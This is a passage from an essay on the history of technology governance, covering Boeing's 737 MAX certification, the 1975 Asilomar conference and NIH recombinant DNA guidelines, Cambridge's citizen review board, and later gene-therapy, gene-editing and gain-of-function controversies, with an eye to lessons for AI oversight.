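Boeing was then losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, and responded with the 737 MAX, which had larger engines in a different position. To make the aircraft handle like older 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at once, up from 0.6 degrees in the original design. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

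A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, and had called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

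Delegation wasn't the only cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the same deception might have worked on government-employed inspectors. The FAA also made a serious mistake after the first crash by letting the aircraft keep flying, even though its analysts estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX two days after China did.

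Employees can check their own organisation if someone protects them from the people they are checking. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, the Navy divided responsibility for safety. The managers in charge of a submarine's cost and schedule can use only designs that a separate technical office has approved, and a third office enforces the rules. By 2011 the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under this system.

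In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each person Boeing chose to act on the agency's behalf. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, a power the agency had earlier withdrawn.

### Which conditions mattered?

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Boeing's 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority behind it | Yes, with its own inspectors | Only where companies broke the law | Yes, but dependent on Boeing for information |
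| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Weaker, since Airbus could gain from Boeing's mistakes |
| Who inspected | Mostly INPO staff and people from other utilities | Each company assessed itself | Boeing's own employees |
| Penalties for poor work | Embarrassment, higher premiums, lost jobs | Gentle pressure from other members | Few before the crashes |

The evidence is strongest for independent inspectors. INPO had them, Responsible Care did not at first, and Boeing paid the inspectors who approved its work. The Navy's experience suggests that who employs inspectors matters less than whether they can reject work without being penalized.

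There is also good evidence that penalties must be severe to work. Peach Bottom's managers put up with more than two years of criticism and a $200,000 fine, but they couldn't ignore a shutdown.

The power to intervene helps only if the regulator knows enough to use it. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX at any time, and the NRC could have closed Davis-Besse. American financial regulators made a similar mistake in 2004, when they let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

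A shared reputation explains why companies set up these bodies, but it is a weaker explanation of whether the bodies work. Chemical companies had as much reason as utilities to fear another disaster. But as King and Lenox observed, a trade association can protect its members' reputation without changing what they emit.

Other explanations for INPO's success are still conjecture. It dealt with only 26 companies in 2011, and for most of its early years they sold electricity in separate territories and hardly competed. That probably made them more willing to share their mistakes, but no comparable industry with fierce competition has tried the same system. INPO's officials may also be right that confidentiality makes people more candid, though nobody has tested what would happen if INPO published its grades.

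The role of insurance is uncertain too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can do the most to reduce harm from rare catastrophes, which companies tend to underestimate, and proposes a specialised insurer for AI developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the argument is reasonable. INPO's record can't confirm it, because a utility with a bad grade faced pressure from fellow executives and the NRC as well as a higher premium, and the effect of the premium can't be separated from the rest.

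## Did Asilomar make genetic engineering safe?

American utilities and chemical companies began to police themselves after disasters, but molecular biologists did so before their work was known to have hurt anyone. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend some genetic engineering experiments. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules. The epidemics they feared never came, and many scientists cite the meeting as proof that researchers can govern themselves.

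Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. A biologist cuts DNA with enzymes, attaches a piece to a carrier such as a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA), and puts the result into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. Researchers can then study the many copies or have the bacteria make a useful protein, such as insulin.

### From a telephone call to a moratorium

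In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan while taking a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into people. Berg was annoyed, but he asked other scientists what they thought and by the autumn had postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson, who later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American medical research, tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

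Two years later, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen in California made the technique much easier by using an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on DNA, so that any two pieces cut with it will join. Boyer described the results at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to lead the study.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The signatories also asked the NIH to form a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

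Scientists everywhere seem to have observed the moratorium, although some thought it unnecessary, according to Katja Grace's case study *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). In most places nobody enforced it, though a French government agency imposed it when reviewing research grants. Grace wrote the study for an institute concerned with risks from AI, and interviewed Berg, his co-organiser David Baltimore and the geneticist George Church.

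Scientists in this field did not always keep informal promises. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had worried about hybrid viruses he was sharing with other laboratories, and the NIH agreed that recipients should sign a promise to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that some of them broke it. The moratorium was probably easier to keep because it was public, lasted only seven months, and covered work that few laboratories were doing yet.

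### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists came to Asilomar, roughly 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg settled the invitation list himself. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Four lawyers also attended. One of them, a law professor, described the meeting in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978).

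The participants knew a great deal about genes but much less about infection. When one working group proposed elaborate safety rules, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had little such experience. Nobody could calculate the risks, because the experiments that might have measured them were on hold.

To get round this, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of scientists stayed up that night and by morning had designed a safer virus for carrying genes.

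The lawyers spoke on the last evening. Dworkin told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone, a point he considered elementary but that shocked them. The organisers then worked through most of the night on a statement and handed it out at 8:30 the next morning, with the meeting due to finish at noon. They had meant to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, but Brenner asked for one anyway. The participants backed the statement overwhelmingly, with only four or five opposed, including Cohen and the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Watson had signed the letter proposing the moratorium, but now wanted the moratorium lifted without strict rules. Lederberg complained that the organisers were "railroading" the group.

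### How the guidelines matched precautions to risk

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH published full guidelines on 23 June 1976. These relied on two kinds of barrier, the first of which was physical containment, with four levels:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with good basic practice |
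| P2 | Restricted access during experiments, and no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| P3 | Controlled entry, air that flows inwards, and safety cabinets for work that might release droplets |
| P4 | An isolated unit with airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers for staff and sterilised waste |

The other barrier was the host organism. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. EK2 meant a strain with added genetic defects, so that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive in natural conditions. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm those defects.

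In a "shotgun" experiment, a biologist looking for a human gene would cut up all the DNA in a human cell, put the fragments into bacteria at random, and search for the colony with the right one. Nobody knows in advance what the other colonies contain, and human DNA is more likely than frog DNA to include a virus that infects humans. The guidelines therefore required either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. A similar experiment with frog DNA needed only a P2 laboratory with EK2 bacteria.

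Neither barrier was enough by itself. A millilitre of dense culture holds around a billion bacteria, so about ten EK2 bacteria might survive a spill of that size. The guidelines also banned some work, such as cloning the genes for the deadliest toxins or deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment.

### Who could enforce the rules

The guidelines, which were not law, governed the NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The guidelines then covered most American academic biologists, who could lose their grants for violating them. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal money after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval.

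Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, but Baltimore told Grace that they obeyed every recommendation. They had money to spend on safety and good reason to fear lawsuits. Academics followed the guidelines less consistently. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified.

The moratorium is fairly good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves briefly without being forced to. The guidelines are better evidence for co-regulation than for self-regulation. Scientists at Asilomar proposed the rules and scientists on the NIH committee refined them, but a federal official issued them and could withhold funding from anyone who broke them. Federal agencies had also paid for most of the conference.

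### Absent people and excluded subjects

The fiercest critics of the research stayed away. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone", but the conference never formally discussed it. Berg seems to have invited one of the group's members, Jonathan Beckwith, who did not come. Another member, Jonathan King, later said that a single left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up". Nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories, and the French participant Philippe Kourilsky regretted the lack of ecologists.

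*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) looks into other absences. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, disliked political questions and kept out of the debate. The immunologist Niels Jerne was on the organising committee but did no work for it. He said he had flu, though a colleague recalled him saying that "the whole damn thing was wrong".

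The most important absentee may have been Matthew Meselson of Harvard. He had isolated one of the first enzymes for cutting DNA and had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969. Cobb found no sign in Meselson's or Berg's papers that anyone had thought of inviting him.

Baltimore told the opening session that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with it. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty banning the military use of altered microbes. The organisers left this out because, Baltimore explained, participants disagreed about whether such a ban would infringe freedom of inquiry. Berg instead offered a vaguer sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

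The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. A resolution at Asilomar would hardly have stopped it, since the Soviet government continued it even after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference. But because the scientists left weapons out of their discussions, they judged the technology's safety only by the risk of accidents.

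The organisers also excluded the genetic alteration of human beings. Berg thought it too remote to discuss usefully, and Baltimore told Grace that scientists felt unqualified to answer moral questions for everyone else. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) shows that the subject was not new. In the late 1950s the American geneticist Hermann Muller publicly recommended cloning outstanding people, and by the mid-1960s West German critics were comparing such ideas to Nazi eugenics. Asilomar narrowed this argument to laboratory accidents. When the public kept worrying about engineered humans, molecular biologists dismissed the fears as speculation, although eminent scientists had been the first to spread such ideas.

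### How Europe helped to loosen the rules

A British working party began studying the hazards in July 1974, before the Asilomar conference. Led by Eric Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge University, it reported in January 1975 that suitable containment could control them. In 1976 Britain set up a national board, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, to consider experiments case by case. Laboratory employees and members of the public sat on it alongside scientists. Britain showed that a country could include outsiders in these decisions and still let the research go ahead.

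Elsewhere in western Europe, the main influence was the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that some EMBO members suspected the Americans had called for a moratorium to protect their own lead. In February 1976 an EMBO committee recommended that European countries adopt the coming NIH guidelines, but it regarded them as the upper limit of what was necessary and then pressed for weaker ones.

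Competition between countries helped the case for looser rules. Around the end of 1977, French authorities approved an experiment in a P3 laboratory with DNA from an adenovirus, which causes respiratory infections. American rules still required a stricter P4 laboratory for such work. At an NIH hearing that December, EMBO's representative said that European scientists were already doing studies that the United States prohibited. The next month, American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. In December 1978, the NIH included most of their recommendations in looser guidelines.

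Experiments later supported the virologists' reasoning. EMBO had paid for tests of bacterial plasmids carrying DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, and none of the plasmids was as infectious as the virus's own DNA. But EMBO's committee did not discuss the final results until February 1980, more than a year after the NIH had changed its rules. The scientists who wanted to do the experiments had largely judged the risk themselves, while warning each government that its researchers would fall behind.

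### Were the hazards real?

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The precautions may explain this record. They certainly improved laboratory habits. Many biochemists had started working with microbes without training in handling them, and Berg told Grace that experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pour gallons of live culture down the drain. Better practice probably protected some researchers from ordinary infections.

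However, containment can't be the main reason no epidemic occurred, because most of those experiments took place after the NIH relaxed the rules. One of the barriers was also weaker than people thought. Researchers had disabled *E. coli* by removing genes it needed to make certain nutrients. Church and his colleagues later found that such bacteria could survive by feeding on the contents of ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open.

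The scientists more likely overestimated the danger. Bacteria take up foreign DNA in nature, and most changes people make to a microbe leave it less able to compete. Some of this was already clear by 1975. The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis had written to Berg in September 1974 that many such combinations must already have arisen in nature, and that those with an advantage would have spread. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but specialists did not generally accept that K-12 was safe until a meeting in 1977. Anderson still believed in 1990 that the conference had suffered from having too few experts on infectious disease. Inviting more of them might have led to looser rules for some experiments.

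Precautions can be reasonable even when the danger turns out to have been overestimated. Berg said that his committee's members had thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none could say the risk was zero. The moratorium held up the experiments for seven months, and Watson complained that the rules delayed his work for about two years. European governments paid for a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg that was soon obsolete. Those delays and that expense seem justified as protection against even a small chance of an epidemic. Grace left open whether the scientists should have known better, and noted that today's experts disagree.

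The scientists were also somewhat lucky, because they had rules for moderate risks and the actual risks turned out to be smaller. But recombinant DNA can produce dangerous organisms, as Australian researchers discovered when they added a gene to mousepox while trying to make mice infertile. In 2001 they reported that the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. Grace doubted that the Asilomar precautions would have helped much against an extreme hazard. If a catastrophic organism would otherwise escape about once a month, precautions that halved the rate would delay the catastrophe by only about a month. We don't know whether the scientists would have given up a whole field of research if it had looked truly dangerous.

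### Did it prove that scientists can govern themselves?

Berg thought the main achievement was public trust. Researchers with good reason to carry on had, in front of reporters, drawn attention to the risks of their own work and stopped it. Dworkin, who was otherwise critical, agreed that this was admirable and doubted that any organiser had gained from it personally. The organisers' rules were also easier to revise as evidence came in than a statute would have been.

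But they had mixed motives. Dworkin repeatedly heard speakers say that it was crucial to avoid outside control, and Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation." So the threat of government action helped produce the self-restraint, much as fear of the regulator later helped discipline nuclear utilities.

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy in 1982, criticised the choice of participants, the exclusion of topics and the handling of dissent. He suggested that the organisers could have sought nominations from public health, environmental and workplace safety groups, but admitted that they might then have lost control of the discussion. The historian Susan Wright used recordings of the final session to show that participants tried several times to add a stronger statement that some experiments should never be done,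 and that Berg and Baltimore resisted. In her account, treating genetic engineering as a problem of containment was a political choice that kept decisions in scientists' hands.

Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study the relationship between science and democracy, were more concerned with how people have used the story since. Hurlbut argued in 2015 that it encourages the belief that scientists should say what is at stake in a new technology, and that law and the public should react only afterwards. That year he, Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha warned against using Asilomar as a model for gene editing, because its organisers had set aside the questions that later proved most divisive. The precedent still appeals to people, and in 2017 a group concerned with AI met at Asilomar and named its principles after the place.

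These critics have a strong argument about legitimacy. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) reports that Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists in 1975 that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. An exchange at a 1973 safety meeting at Asilomar illustrates his point. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting for a cure for cancer. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the research. Knowledge of viruses could not settle that disagreement, and the outsiders who might have died were not at the meeting.

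Self-interest also affected the technical judgements. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

Berg and Baltimore claimed less for Asilomar than many of their admirers do. They told Grace that it had succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and that the same method would not suit disputes about values, such as the one over stem cells. In 1975 they could keep values off the programme only while the discussion stayed among scientists. By the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was holding hearings on recombinant DNA, and bills in Congress followed.

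## What happened when the public took up recombinant DNA?

Scientists had kept the discussion at Asilomar mostly among themselves, but they still disagreed when they got home. In early 1976 Harvard planned to convert two rooms in its biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest kind under the guidelines the NIH was about to issue. Some of Harvard's own biologists thought this was unsafe. Within a year the city had halted the work, put the question to a board of residents, and passed the country's first local law on recombinant DNA.

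### How the city found out

Harvard had to hold a public meeting before it could start building. It placed the notice in a local paper's classified advertisements, and the notice mentioned renovation, viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Few people came. The city manager saw no reason to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue.

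The biologist Ruth Hubbard, one of Harvard's dissenters, then asked whether visitors to the laboratory might become infected. Worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch a university committee review the plan. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

Vellucci had feuded with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He knew little about molecular biology. At the first hearing, on 23 June, he told Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations (transcript of *Hypothetical Risk*, MIT's film about the hearings). He also warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to an anniversary article in Cambridge Day (2026). When councillors asked whether the risk was zero,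 scientists replied with probabilities, which did little to reassure the audience.

But Vellucci also asked a good question. The chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee had told the *Phoenix* there was no reason to talk just about Cambridge, since an escaped organism could spread anywhere. Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if it happened in Brookline, where the dean lived, and the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position.

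On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, and later extended it by three months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by critics who wanted a complete halt, complained at the time that the moratorium applied only to experiments needing a P3 or P4 laboratory and that other work at Harvard and MIT was continuing. Some histories nonetheless say it covered all recombinant DNA work in the city.

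### How nine residents judged a technical question

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had considered mixing supporters, opponents and neutral members, but expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists. The city faced the question only because biologists disagreed, and he doubted that he could find experts who had not already made up their minds.

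He chose nine residents, none of whom did biological research. They included the city's health commissioner, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun from a local hospital. Some of them probably knew more about infection than many of the molecular biologists at Asilomar. They weren't all neutral, since one member, Sheldon Krimsky, sympathised with Science for the People.

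They had to decide only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, and they left the philosophical questions about genetic engineering alone. They could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports. For about four months they met twice a week and ran their sessions like a jury trial, hearing and questioning both sides. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. Scheffler reports that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

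This procedure let the members judge how well each side answered the other's objections and ask what would happen if a safeguard failed. They didn't have to calculate the risk, which the scientists couldn't do either. In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions.

The council agreed by nine votes to none on 7 February, and even Vellucci voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, and added several rules:

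- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria at least as weak as EK2, the NIH's category for strains that should rarely survive outside a laboratory.
- Laboratories had to check the purity of their bacterial strains and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report any unusual illnesses.
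- Each institution's safety committee had to include laboratory technicians and a community member approved by the city's health board.
- Nobody could do experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2.

A new city committee could visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their facilities. If the NIH later relaxed its requirements for an experiment, the committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

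Several of these rules would help people notice a containment failure early, which was sensible when nobody knew how likely a failure was. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that the board's work impressed both Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed it.

The case shows that lay people can reach a reasonable judgement on a question that divided Nobel laureates. It doesn't show that they judge technical risks better than scientists, because the residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the NIH. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the residents also seem to have overlooked deliberate misuse. George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people had ignored it and that almost all the discussion had been about accidents.

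The delay lasted seven months, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*. Even after that, David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge prohibited work that the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories until theirs was ready. By then the NIH had relaxed its rules, and nobody used the new laboratory for P3 experiments (Leber 2025, *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*). Leber argues that historians have overstated Cambridge's importance, partly because MIT built a large archive about the dispute while it was happening. Cities such as San Diego, Princeton and Berkeley had similar disputes.

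### Why Congress passed no law

In March 1977 protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. Two bills to regulate recombinant DNA were before Congress, and 14 more followed over the next few years. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan recalls that people thought a law was inevitable and were arguing only about its contents.

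The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate both universities and industry. Biologists responded with a campaign to persuade Congress and the press that the research was safe, and in the autumn Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977). Congress never agreed on any of the other bills. New evidence had strengthened the biologists' case, but they also had an obvious interest in arguing that their research was safe.

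Just as Kennedy was giving up, the journal *Science* revealed that the San Francisco researchers cloning the rat insulin gene had used an uncertified plasmid. Cook-Deegan concluded that the breach began as a misunderstanding, because the NIH's advisory committee had approved the plasmid but its director had not yet certified it. The researchers later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe than the first. They announced their success at a press conference in May 1977 without mentioning the breach. Official investigators took no further action, though a federal judge in a patent case later doubted that they had learned everything. The breach posed no real danger, but the public learned of it from a reporter rather than from the scientists or the NIH.

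The public got seats on the NIH's advisory committee instead of new legislation. In 1978, Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, ordered the NIH to add several non-scientists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Paul Berg and other scientists protested because they feared that lay members would not understand the issues. LeRoy Walters, who later served on the committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this amounted to an unspoken bargain in which the enlarged committee kept control of the research. The bargain left companies free of binding federal rules just as genetic engineering was becoming a business.

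### Why companies came to prefer local rules

At first, biotechnology companies tried to avoid places like Cambridge. Genentech chose an industrial district of South San Francisco because it feared that public demands for regulation would be greater elsewhere. Biogen, founded by scientists in Geneva in 1978, spread its laboratories across several countries so that no single city or nation could stop its work. When it looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned that Cambridge's committee would limit what the company could do.

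Scheffler found in Biogen's internal documents that the company chose Cambridge anyway. Its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one executive argued that Cambridge had already had its battle over recombinant DNA, while nearby communities remained uncertain. The company's enquiry then revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. Biogen helped negotiate a replacement, which the council passed in 1981. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but not an annual public permit review, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a site and didn't want to risk losing permission to use it.

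Another company, the Genetics Institute, met opposition in two cities that had no rules on recombinant DNA. Its founder, Mark Ptashne, the biologist behind Harvard's P3 laboratory, first wanted to put it in neighbouring Somerville. About 200 residents turned up to discuss the plan in early 1981, and the city appeared ready to consider a total ban. The company then tried Boston, where it met more protests and a new ordinance. It moved to Cambridge in 1982.

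On 4 June that year a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company was seeking permission for a plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the scale the city then allowed. Biogen said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president ended up taking samples from nearby sewers and answering officials' questions. The plant still opened a year later, and Vellucci attended the opening, where he joked that Biogen's treasurer was on the way to the city's offices with the tax payments.

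By then few people were protesting, but towns kept adopting rules because, according to Scheffler, builders needed loans. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to another use. Venture capitalists preferred to pay for scientists, so companies went to banks, which worried that local opposition would delay construction. Lenders and landlords asked Cambridge's committee for proof that a company had the city's approval. In the early 1990s the state's biotechnology association began offering towns a model ordinance much like Cambridge's. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world.

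This is good evidence that an industry can grow quickly under strict rules and that some companies will accept tougher rules if they are predictable, but much weaker evidence that the rules caused the growth. Biogen wanted to be near two famous universities, and the San Francisco area developed a large biotechnology industry under lighter regulation. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds of Massachusetts companies still worried that local rules would be an obstacle.

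The rules also became easier to accept once most scientists believed the work was safe, so companies might not have welcomed them if the danger had been serious. The industry's model ordinance gave decisions to local health boards instead of public hearings, which made approval more predictable but left residents with less of a say than they had won in 1976.

### Jesse Gelsinger and He Jiankui

From the mid-1980s the NIH's committee also reviewed proposals for gene therapy, which puts DNA into patients to treat disease. It reviewed them in public, using a list of more than 100 questions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, also reviewed these trials, but in private.

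In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a rare liver disorder but was fairly healthy. Researchers had given him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and his immune system reacted violently. The FDA found that the team had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and it suspended the university's gene therapy trials. The researcher in charge, James Wilson, had founded a company with a financial interest in the work.

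The problem went beyond one university. When the NIH asked other researchers about trials with similar viruses, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. Its rules required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Scientists' own norms had failed badly. Federal agencies did most of the work to correct the problem, and in 2005 two of the institutions involved paid about $1 million to settle the government's claims.

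Norms also failed to stop He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited human embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support. Several foreign scientists knew something about He's plans, but none spoke out publicly. Scientists condemned He after the announcement, but the punishment came from a Chinese court, which sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

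Public law already restricted such work in many other countries. Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues (2024), in *Governing with public engagement*, cite a European convention that prohibits inheritable changes to human genes and an American restriction that Congress has renewed in its spending laws every year since 2015. They recommend an international system through which scientists could report concerns anonymously. This could help in cases like He's, where people know about an experiment beforehand but have no obvious place to report it.

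Barlevy and colleagues also consulted 150 Americans in four public forums. Many participants wanted ordinary people represented in decisions, though some preferred to leave them to qualified experts. The forums were a weaker form of public participation than the Cambridge board because they advised experts and had no direct influence on whether any experiment went ahead.

### Enhanced pathogens

In 2011, the public learned that two research teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such experiments show which mutations to look for in nature. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and cause the pandemic that researchers are trying to prevent. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. They then decided for themselves to resume, although many critics disagreed.

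The federal government later used its funding to limit "gain-of-function" research, which could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. It stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries including China and Iran, and suspended funding for it in the United States until officials could write a stricter policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

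Scientists' norms produced a pause of about a year, and public funding rules have been the main restraint since. These rules, like the NIH's 1976 guidelines, don't directly bind laboratories that use only private money. The order told officials to develop a strategy for those laboratories and to propose legislation where the government lacked the necessary powers.

### Mirror life and the return to Asilomar

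Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of most of them. A "mirror" bacterium would use the opposite forms, so human immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other organisms that normally attack bacteria might not harm it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

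Scientists' norms have been the main restraint on mirror-cell research so far. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project to develop mirror cells. But nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, so researchers give up much less by stopping now than they would if they were close to a useful product. The warning may still prove valuable, since governments have time to act before anyone has the technology.

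Adamala was among about 300 people who met at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original conference. According to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the organisers tried to make the meeting as diverse as possible and invited many younger researchers. One subject was engineered microbes that would live outside the laboratory, such as bacteria that could find and repair cracks in concrete. The original rules relied on containment, which doesn't help with organisms meant for release.

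The 2025 meeting, like the first, could not make binding rules. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, thought it had been appropriate to gather the experts in 1975 because so few people did this kind of research that they could keep it more or less under control. He now believes that researchers should not make these decisions alone. He also found it hard to imagine another meeting like the original, because the tools are now so cheap and widespread.

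## Have governments done better when they led?

The mistakes of engineers and scientists count against engineer-led governance only if governments would have done better. Three government-led efforts went badly. Officials backed the OSI networking standards, which lost to TCP/IP, the Atomic Energy Commission hid unfavorable safety results while it promoted reactors, and the US government's Clipper chip failed. But British embryo research and American steamboats did well after the state took charge. Early American aviation is harder to classify because the industry itself asked for federal regulation.

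### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Britain in 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. They often produce more embryos than the patient needs, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes how the public grew more critical of IVF after the initial excitement. Some people opposed all research on embryos, while others wanted to allow it for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive.

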